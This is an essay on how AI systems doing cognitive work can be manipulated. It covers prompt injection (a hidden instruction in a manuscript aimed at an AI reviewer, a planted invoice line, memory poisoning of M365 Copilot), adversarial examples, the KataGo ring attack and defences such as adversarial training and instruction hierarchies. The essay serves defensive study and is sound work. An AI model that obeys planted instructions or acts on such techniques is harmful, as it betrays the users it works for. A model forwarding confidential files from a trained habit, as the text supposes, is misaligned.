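# Robustness against manipulation as a condition for trusting AI with cognitive work

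## What it means to manipulate an AI system that does cognitive work

Cognitive work consists of reading, judging, deciding or advising, such as reviewing loan applications, refereeing a manuscript or handling someone's correspondence. People used to do all of it, but organisations now give a growing share to AI systems. The people who supply the material those systems read often have a stake in the outcome. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky included resistance to manipulation among the things society must require of an algorithm that takes over such a role. Trust in the system is warranted when its actual abilities justify relying on it, though people can also feel trust without that justification.

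Three examples will recur. A bank screens loan applications with a statistical model that turns the fields of a form (income, debts, years in the job) into a score. A conference reviews submitted papers with a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An office worker has an assistant, also built on a language model, that reads her mail, searches her files and can send replies. Unlike the other two systems, which only deliver judgements, the assistant also acts. It is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a terminal.

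### What sets manipulation apart

Manipulating an AI system that does cognitive work means deliberately shaping what it reads or learns from so that it serves the manipulator instead of the people it works for. A close equivalent in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) is an "integrity violation", in which an attacker makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants instead.

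Ordinary error differs from manipulation because nobody chose it. A screener that turns down a creditworthy nurse because her shift pay looks irregular has made a mistake, and NIST leaves that sort of inaccuracy outside the field. The distinction matters because an error rate measured in testing is an average over inputs that nobody picked to cause errors. If the AI reviewer misjudges one manuscript in fifty, the conference can expect roughly the same rate next year, as long as authors keep writing papers the way they did. Once an author can search for the kind of manuscript the reviewer misjudges and submit it, the earlier rate is of very little use for predicting the reviewer's errors.

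Misuse by the system's own user is a separate problem from manipulation. If the office worker asks her assistant to draft a fraudulent invoice and it does, the assistant has done what she wanted, and the harm falls on someone else. The distinction is less clear when the system is supposed to work for someone other than the user. A loan applicant typing into the bank's chat window is a user, but the chatbot is supposed to work for the bank.

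Finally, a model may misbehave without anyone manipulating it. An assistant might forward a confidential file because of a bad habit it learned in training. This is a serious fault, but it involves manipulation only if someone learns of the habit and exploits it.

### One stream of text

Language models can be manipulated in a way that older software cannot, because of how they take in text. A model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. That single sequence contains everything that bears on its answer, such as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the email the assistant has just fetched. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the prompt that describes the task, *d* is the outside data, and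 ‖ means joining one text to the end of the other. Nothing in that operation stops *d* from containing a task of its own.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's text, so that the database cannot parse the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and because training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In December 2025, David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may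 be worse)* that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves.

The problem is not limited to file formats, because no one can tell from a sentence alone whether an assistant should follow it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user has asked for a summary, that line is content to report. If she has asked the assistant to carry out what the document says, the same line is a legitimate command.

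Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the sequence in tags that label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. They train the model to give each label its proper weight, but nothing forces it to do so. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags affect the role a model assigns to text. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that only the tags differed. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, which included the model's own reasoning. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The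 style of the passages had outweighed their tags. The gardening test used one model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

This is true of current designs, and researchers are trying others. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes small experimental models that read system, user and output text as separate streams and resist planted instructions better. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for models that lack an enforced separation between instructions and data. Even if a perfect separation kept a model from following instructions in a letter, false statements in the letter could still mislead it.

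### The routes

Any list of ways to manipulate an AI system is partly a choice. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found more than twenty public datasets that describe prompt injection alone in incompatible vocabularies. Sorting attacks by the weakness they exploit is most useful here.

The oldest way to manipulate an AI system is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. NIST traces precursors to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the phenomenon famous and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which reported it in deep image networks. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. The search only approximates the smallest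 change, but it found a hardly visible one for every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

Their results on handwritten digits show that ordinary accuracy has little to do with robustness against manipulation. One small network misread 1.64% of ordinary test images. On its training images, random noise of strength 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) caused no errors, but changes of average strength 0.058, which the search had chosen for that network, made it misread every image. Altered images also fooled networks other than the one they targeted, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks, so an attacker can practise on his own model. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the subject is still open. The loan screener has no instructions to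 hijack, but an applicant could still manipulate it by adjusting the declared figures that move the score most and attract the least attention.

A jailbreak is a user request that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play. By the distinctions above, this is mostly misuse. It matters for cognitive work because the same techniques can also work when they appear in material the model reads during a task. Ye and colleagues found that imitating the model's own reasoning style worked both when a user typed the imitation and when an agent read it on a web page.

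Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means planting instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In the direct form, the person typing to the model plants the instructions, as when a loan applicant uses a bank's chat window to override the rules the bank has given its chatbot. In the indirect form, a third party plants them. For example, an author might hide an instruction to recommend acceptance in a manuscript, where an AI reviewer will read it but it is invisible on the printed page. Of the 37 attack papers collected in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four present attacks meant to tamper with an AI reviewer's scores. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for the indirect form. An injection can corrupt the result of an ordinary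 task without triggering any strange action. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice with a planted line that makes the assistant report a lower total when its user asks for a summary.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a system's training data or stored memory so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. NIST, which uses the term only for training data, notes that some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Chang and colleagues describe a case of memory poisoning in Microsoft's M365 Copilot. Researchers planted an instruction in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary its user wanted and asked whether it had helped. Either answer caused it to store a malicious rule that affected later conversations. Deleting the document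 does not remove such a rule from memory, and the system may treat the rule as trusted guidance.

Manipulation can also take the form of persuasion that contains no instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds and who receives a message from a customer saying his refund never arrived. The message only makes a claim, which may be false. OpenAI says that the most effective attacks it sees in the real world increasingly resemble social engineering, and that spotting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the same way, the loan screener may be given an invented salary, and the reviewer may be given invented results. These cases also make manipulation harder to define, since every applicant tries to make a good impression. A flattering but truthful application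 still gives the bank the information it needs to decide well, while a forged payslip does not. Many cases fall between these two, and a filter that looks for planted instructions doesn't help with any of them.

### Robust against whom?

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps doing its task correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. The digit network, for example, was robust against noise but not against a search algorithm. The claim therefore needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can see and change, how often they can try, and what they want. A threat model for the mail assistant might read as follows.

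| Question | The mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | An outsider who knows the user's address and has no access to her account |
| What can they change? | The mails and attachments they send, and the web pages they link to; never the user's request, the system prompt or the model |
| What can they see? | Public documentation and any replies they receive; they can also subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it |
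| How often can they try? | As often as the spam filter lets them, over months, at almost no cost |
| What do they want? | A copy of confidential mail, a payment to the wrong account, a false summary, or a lasting rule in the assistant's memory |

Changing any row of the table changes the threat. If the attacker controls a colleague's account, the same mail arrives from a source that many systems treat as trusted, and restrictions on outside senders no longer apply. If the assistant keeps no memory, the attacker can't achieve the last goal in the table. The user's habits also matter. OpenAI warns that a broad request to go through the inbox and do whatever is necessary makes hidden instructions more likely to succeed. The paper reviewer needs a different table, because an author can normally submit only once per deadline but can practice privately without limit.

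Published threat models are often narrower than this. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) assumes an attacker who can insert an instruction into the data and who knows, but cannot alter, the user's instruction and the prompt format. The attack succeeds when the model responds to the inserted instruction. This is a clear and reasonable model to test against, but a system that passed the test perfectly could still pay out on a refund claim that is false and contains no inserted instruction.

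### Counting successes

Testers usually assess robustness by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. They may attack the model alone or the model with its safeguards, which are protections that developers add around it, such as a classifier that checks inputs or outputs. They usually report an attack success rate, a term easily misread because it can mean either the share of attempts that succeed (per attempt) or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds (per scenario).

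If an attacker makes a hundred attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times in all, the success rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all ten successes fall in one scenario and 100% if each scenario has one. When every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 63% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent. In some scenarios, every attempt fails, and an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts.

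The relevant success rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An author with one submission cares about the chance that an attack in that manuscript succeeds, and the conference should too. For someone who can email an assistant every day, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI reports that one attack on its email-reading agent worked 50% of the time in testing. This is a per-attempt rate for one attack and one particular user request.

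The source of the attacks also matters. Testers may use a fixed list of known attacks or an adaptive attack, which they revise to defeat the particular defence they are testing. A low attack success rate on a fixed list shows only that the system resists the attacks on that list, and even a long list may lack variety. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public contest in which participants attacked an email assistant, holds 208,095 distinct attack samples, but Chang and colleagues point out that it is built around four scenarios.

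## The case that robustness must come before trust

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that when an algorithm takes over "cognitive work with social dimensions" from people, it inherits the social requirements of that work. They think designing a robot arm that won't crush bystanders is no more of an ethical problem than designing a sofa that won't catch fire. A program that recommends which mortgages to approve is different, because society already had expectations of the people who made those decisions, such as that a rejected applicant could find out why.

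Bostrom and Yudkowsky's requirements for AI include transparency, predictability and robustness against manipulation. Judges, for example, provide predictability by following precedent, partly so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate robustness with a machine-vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs. Someone may deliberately search for a flaw, such as a shape that stops the system from recognising a pistol lying next to it. Almost no luggage contains a weapon, so a scanner that passed every bag would be right nearly every time. Its accuracy over all luggage is therefore almost useless to an airport, which needs to know how it handles the few bags that someone has packed to fool it.

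Bostrom and Yudkowsky call robustness against manipulation an ordinary criterion in information security, "nearly *the* criterion". Articles in machine-learning journals of the time rarely mentioned it and more often dealt with topics such as how an algorithm scales up on larger parallel computers. Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial examples two years later, in 2013. The section closes with a list that includes incorruptibility along with responsibility, transparency, auditability, predictability and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration".

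### From an important criterion to a precondition

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that robustness is important and that designers must consider it. They do not say that nobody should trust a system without it. The difference matters, because a designer can consider a criterion and then trade it away for speed or cost. A European Union expert group went further in 2019 when it made technical robustness one of seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* recounts. But a requirement on an official list is not an argument. An argument for the precondition needs something like these premises:

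1. A system that takes over a piece of cognitive work inherits the requirements that applied to the people who did it.
2. One of those requirements is that outsiders cannot steer the result by bribery or trickery.
3. Some of the people who supply the system's material want to steer the result and are able to try.
4. A system's accuracy on ordinary material does not show how it will perform on material that someone has chosen to make it fail.
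5. Trust is warranted only when there is good evidence that the system will do the work properly in the conditions where people use it.

If all five hold, nobody has warrant to trust the system without evidence of its robustness.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim that an AI inherits the requirements of the work it takes over, though they assert this more than they argue for it. The claim extends to manipulation, although one might doubt this because a loan clerk who takes a bribe knows what he is doing, while a screening model can only be fooled. The bank wanted an honest clerk mostly because it cared who got its loans, and it is as badly off lending to people who know how to fool the model as it was lending to people who bribed the clerk.

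The argument assumes that someone wants to steer the result, so it applies only to systems like the loan screener, the paper reviewer and the mail assistant. Nobody is trying to steer a program that sorts someone's holiday photographs, so its owner needs to know only its ordinary accuracy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that good performance in ordinary testing does not reliably predict good performance under attack. If it did, a bank could rely on ordinary tests of its screener.

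### What a few hostile files do to an error rate

Suppose the bank tests its screener on honest files and finds that it misjudges 0.1% of them. In use, 2% of the files come from applicants who have learned how to mislead it, and 90% of those files succeed. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others. With *e* for the error rate on honest files, *h* for the share of hostile files and *s* for the rate at which hostile files succeed, the overall error rate is

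(1 − *h*) × *e* + *h* × *s* = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.019

The screener is wrong on about 1.9% of all files, nineteen times its tested rate. Out of 100,000 files it makes 98 mistakes on honest applicants and 1,800 on dishonest ones.

Improving accuracy on honest files barely reduces the total error rate. Halving the error rate on those files lowers the total from 1.90% to 1.85%, while halving the success rate of hostile files lowers it to about 1%. To keep the total within twice the tested rate, the developers would have to hold the success rate of hostile files to about 5%. Errors on honest files also fall in both directions and partly cancel out in the bank's accounts, whereas each successful hostile file produces the decision its author wanted. The share of hostile files will also rise above 2% as applicants learn that a trick works nine times in ten. If it reached 10%, the screener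 would be wrong on about 9% of everything it reads.

None of this shows that *s* is high for any real system. A serious reply could be that a good enough screener has few flaws left to find, so improving its ordinary accuracy also makes it more robust. Researchers have tested this reply in a setting that ought to favour it.

### The Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It played far better than any human, and it had learned by playing against itself, so throughout training it faced an opponent that was trying to beat it.

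Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see the numbers inside it, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. Its initial training took 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. That was enough to win 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

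The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, and it found a deeper flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. More search helps KataGo less than one might hope. At 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step in exploring possible continuations), KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

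This adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, and it defeats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. Checking KataGo's confidence would not have exposed this flaw, because its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and falls only at the end, often a single move before the capture.

A person can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He used the attack to beat a top-ranked bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of his games. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker player places before the game starts. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that head start would be virtually certain to beat anyone,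 human or machine.

Humans do much worse against these programs in honest play. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in July 2026. He had studied the program for months and received two handicap stones, and he said afterwards that he could not be confident of winning consistently on those terms. KataGo's version had changed since Pelrine's games, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the version change alone can't easily explain the gap between Shin receiving two stones and Pelrine giving nine.

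KataGo's developer gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research. Rings of stones are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets too little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups of stones does not carry over well enough. The same could happen to a loan screener. It is trained on past applications, and a dishonest applicant has a strong incentive to look for a kind of application that was not among them.

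#### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences to see whether the flaw could be repaired now that it was widely known. They regarded Go as a favourable case because an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, the programs are far better than people, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack.

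KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest defense in December 2022, when he started a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions with rings in them. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further until it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same against the December 2023 network, and their adversary won 65% at that setting. *Beyond the Board* reports that the figure falls to 27% when KataGo makes 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, and the researchers then trained another successful adversary.

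For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the defender. The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board and so might fail to detect that a long chain of stones closes on itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

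| Defence | Original ring attack | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games that start from ring positions | Wins no games | One wins 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 network) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Wins a few per cent at most | One wins 42% at 65,536 visits; another wins 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | Wins 2.5% at 512 visits | One wins 78% at 65,536 visits |

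Each defence held up well against the old attack and failed against a new one. Nearly all the new attacks still used rings, and a human player would see only slight differences between them. The defences did increase the computing power an attacker needed. After the nine rounds, the adversary that won 42% of its games took 26% as much computing power to train as the defender, and attackers trained with less did poorly once the defender searched deeply. Wang and colleagues had earlier thought it plausible that far more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing power, and the later results don't rule that out.

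More recent work has not shown that the flaw is fixed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Ju and colleagues started 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and let the original adversary play on from there. It succeeded against the mixed network in 23.91% of games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. The mixed network was better at judging rings, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and newly trained adversaries had defeated the earlier defences. In August 2026 the KataGo project added the first transformer networks to its public training run. It had described them as stronger and more efficient than all its previous models, but greater strength is not evidence that the flaw has gone.

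Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and we can't infer how vulnerable a loan screener is from results in a board game. But the results do refute the general claim that a system good enough at its task will therefore be robust. They also show why adding hostile files to the bank's tests wouldn't be enough. The bank should add them, but it could include only the kinds it already knew about.

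### What the accounts of trust require

The remaining premise is that warranted trust requires evidence about the conditions of use. Philosophers and psychologists have given quite different accounts of trust, some of which do not require robustness.

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expect them to. Trust differs from reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, and might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. If an AI system has neither good will nor ill will, people can rely on it but cannot trust it in Baier's sense, so its robustness cannot be a condition for trusting *it*. The account applies instead to trust in the people who deploy the system.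 An office worker who uses a mail assistant accepts that her employer and the assistant's developer could harm her. If outsiders can manipulate the assistant, she is also exposed to the ill will of anyone who can email her, though she never agreed to trust them, and an employer who knew this and didn't tell her would have let her down.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people work with machines, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little leave a useful system idle. Trust can be calibrated even if the system is not robust. For example, someone who knows that her assistant is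 easy to manipulate might only let it sort newsletters. But she needs to know how robust the assistant is to calibrate her trust, and heavy reliance is justified only if it is in fact robust.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues, defines trust in terms of a "contract", a particular behaviour that a person expects a model to maintain. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that behaviour. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. Whether robustness is necessary then depends on the contract. A contract to score applications correctly, whoever wrote them and for whatever reason, includes robustness by definition, while a contract to score honest applications correctly does not. The narrower contract is of little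 use to a bank that receives forged payslips, but a vendor may well have tested only that one. Trusting the screener to meet the broader contract would then be unwarranted, even if it had never made a mistake.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek come closest to treating robustness as necessary for trust, though they were not writing about attackers. *Grounds for Trust* (2018) concerns computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that scientists may still trust the results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it yields correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from checking the program against its specification and against the world, from its record of past successes and failures, from expert judgement, and from robustness analysis. By robustness analysis they mean checking whether several models agree on a result, not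 whether a system resists manipulation.

Their account fits simulations well because a storm does not change course to make the forecaster's model fail, whereas applicants do something very like that. If reliability means being right on most of the cases a system actually meets, then a system that meets hostile cases has to handle enough of them correctly, and robustness becomes part of reliability. The account also needs more caution about track records. KataGo's years of good service had shown how it dealt with people who were not looking for its weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

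### How strong a claim

"Robustness must come before trust" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The most demanding version holds that nobody should trust a system without a guarantee. For some models a guarantee is possible. Researchers can sometimes prove, for instance, that no change to an image below a certain size will alter a network's answer, and they call such a network certifiably robust. A guarantee is appealing after the Go results, in which every defence passed some tests and then failed. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in research on adversarial examples, where each defence responds to particular attacks and an attacker needs only one undefended route. But it argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A proof covers only the changes it specifies. The bank might prove that no applicant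 can flip a decision by changing a declared figure by 2%, and it would still lend to an applicant who declared twice his real salary. Taken strictly, this version would also rule out trusting almost any complex system and most people.

A more moderate version makes trust proportional to how well a system resists the attacker it can expect. Tseng and colleagues measure one side of this, the computing power needed to train a winning adversary. An attack that takes thousands of processor-days is no threat to a bank making small personal loans if each applicant has to do that computation himself. But usually only the first attacker has to. Once the ring attack was public, Pelrine needed only the game records, and other players used it against several other Go programs. The bank should therefore base its estimate of the expected attacker on the easiest attack in circulation and revise it whenever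 someone publishes a better one. It also has to consider the damage a successful attack would do, because a level of resistance that is fine for a reminder service may be far too low for payments.

Others hold that trust should depend on the whole deployed system, not on the model inside it. If a forged payslip fools the screener but the bank phones the employer before paying out, the bank loses nothing even though the model failed. Similarly, KataGo's rule against early passing stopped the program from acting on the network's misjudgement without correcting the misjudgement itself. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that keeps rewording planted instructions until they get past an agent's defences, found that CaMeL and ROPE were the most robust. Both restrict where the values an agent passes to its tools may come from, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. For example, the address for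 an outgoing payment could never come from an incoming email. But protections outside the model also need testing against new attacks, since KataGo's rule against passing did not stop the ring attack.

The five premises support both the claim about proportion and the claim about whole systems, which are compatible. They imply that trust requires good evidence about performance in the conditions of use, and a bank can have such evidence about a well-guarded system that contains a fallible model. The demand for a guarantee needs a further premise, that only proof counts as good evidence. The Go results give that premise some support where attackers are skilled, patient and well funded, but much less where a tested defence makes an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

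Robustness is also not enough for trust on any of these versions of the argument. Nobody manipulates the algorithm in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's own mortgage example. The bank has hidden applicants' race from it, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, perhaps because the algorithm relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. Making the algorithm secure against forgers would not remove this injustice. Similarly, an assistant that resists every planted instruction could still overstep by forwarding a confidential file because of a bad habit from its training.

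## The case for making the model itself resistant

A loan clerk with ten years' experience is harder to fool than a new one. Some of what she learned from forged payslips helps her spot kinds of forgery she has never seen. Many researchers think an AI model can learn to resist manipulation in a similar way. One advantage is that a resistant model keeps its resistance in every product built on it, whereas a guard on the bank's payment system protects only payments. Those products include the AI reviewer, which takes no action that a guard could block.

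In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) present a trained model as evidence against the common claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, though they still want other protections around it. Those who favor making the model itself resistant can accept the claimed proofs that perfect resistance is impossible and still hold that training can make successful manipulation rare and difficult.

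### Training on the worst case

Most of this work builds on adversarial training, whose standard form comes from image recognition. In ordinary training, a program shows a network an image, measures the network's error as a number called the loss, and adjusts the network's parameters to lower it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using the worst permitted version of each image instead. Their objective is

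min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)~*D*</sub> [ max<sub>*δ*∈*S*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *D* the data, *θ* the parameters, *L* the loss, *δ* a change to the image and *S* the set of permitted changes. The inner part finds the permitted change that does the most harm to each image. The outer part chooses the parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible on average over the data.

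In practice, the program alternates between the two. It changes each image in a batch in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls the change back whenever it leaves *S*. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. It has to repeat the search throughout training, because a change that caused a mistake with the old parameters may not cause one with the new ones.

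Madry and colleagues tried this on small colour photographs and let every pixel value move by up to 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the attacked photographs from 3.5% to 45.8%, so the network still got more than half of them wrong. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The training also prepared the network only for changes in *S*, and an attacker can make changes outside it.

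### Guarantees for images, and the trouble with text

Adversarial training offers no guarantee even within *S*, since the search may miss the worst change. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) showed how to get a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

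A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds still overlap almost entirely, so the vote cannot change much. If the leading label wins a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the votes, the runner-up wins *p*<sub>B</sub>, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, then no change shorter than

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

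can alter the winner. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With shares of 90% and 10% and *σ* = 0.5, *R* is about 0.64. Because the program estimates the shares from a finite sample, the guarantee carries a small, known chance of being wrong.

The guarantee is that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. It also covers very little. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of test images against changes shorter than 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a standard ImageNet picture, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step.

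A small distance between pictures has a clear meaning, since two images that differ by less than a brightness step look the same to a person. Text has no such measure. Inserting the word "not" can reverse a referee's verdict, while an author can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its meaning. Someone who plants an instruction in a manuscript can also add as many sentences as they like, so the change need not be small. Researchers can prove guarantees for restricted edits, such as an added passage of limited length, but a bank screening applications cannot make applicants respect the limit. The case for resistance in language models therefore has to rest on training and testing.

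### Whose instructions count

Much of the training aims to teach models a ranking of instruction sources. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, is the system prompt, the application's developer, the user, and the results of tools, such as a fetched web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. It starts with every possible response and keeps those that satisfy the highest-ranked instructions. Each lower source's instructions then narrow the set further, unless none of the remaining responses satisfies them, in which case the model should ignore them. Under this rule, a loan applicant typing into the bank's chat window can ask for a shorter answer but cannot cancel the bank's lending policy.

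Guo and colleagues found the ranking hard to train for several reasons. A model may fail a test because the task was difficult rather than because it obeyed the wrong source. If another model does the grading, the trained model may learn to exploit the grader. It may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. They therefore used very easy tasks that a short program can grade, such as including a certain word in every reply. During training, an attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to cause a violation, tries it on the current version of the defender (the model being trained) and revises it within a fixed budget. The defender then trains by reinforcement learning, producing several responses and becoming more likely to produce the kind that scored well. This has the same structure as Madry's method, except that the inner search is over language instead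 of pixel values.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and then had 127 paid red-teamers revise their attacks against it, typically competing for a $510 bounty on each combination of model and task type. The red-teamers eventually succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

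The gains also extended to tasks outside the training, which supports the argument from reach. The trained model resisted every attack in a fixed internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%, and followed written safety policies better. But those attacks did not adapt to the model. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed as it trained.

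### Marking data as data

A ranking helps only if the model can tell which source a text came from, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh the tags meant to identify its source. Several methods try to strengthen the distinction between sources. StruQ puts outside data in a separate message type, marked with reserved markers that outsiders cannot produce, and trains the model on examples in which the correct answer ignores an instruction planted in the data. SecAlign shows the model two answers to each such example, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first.

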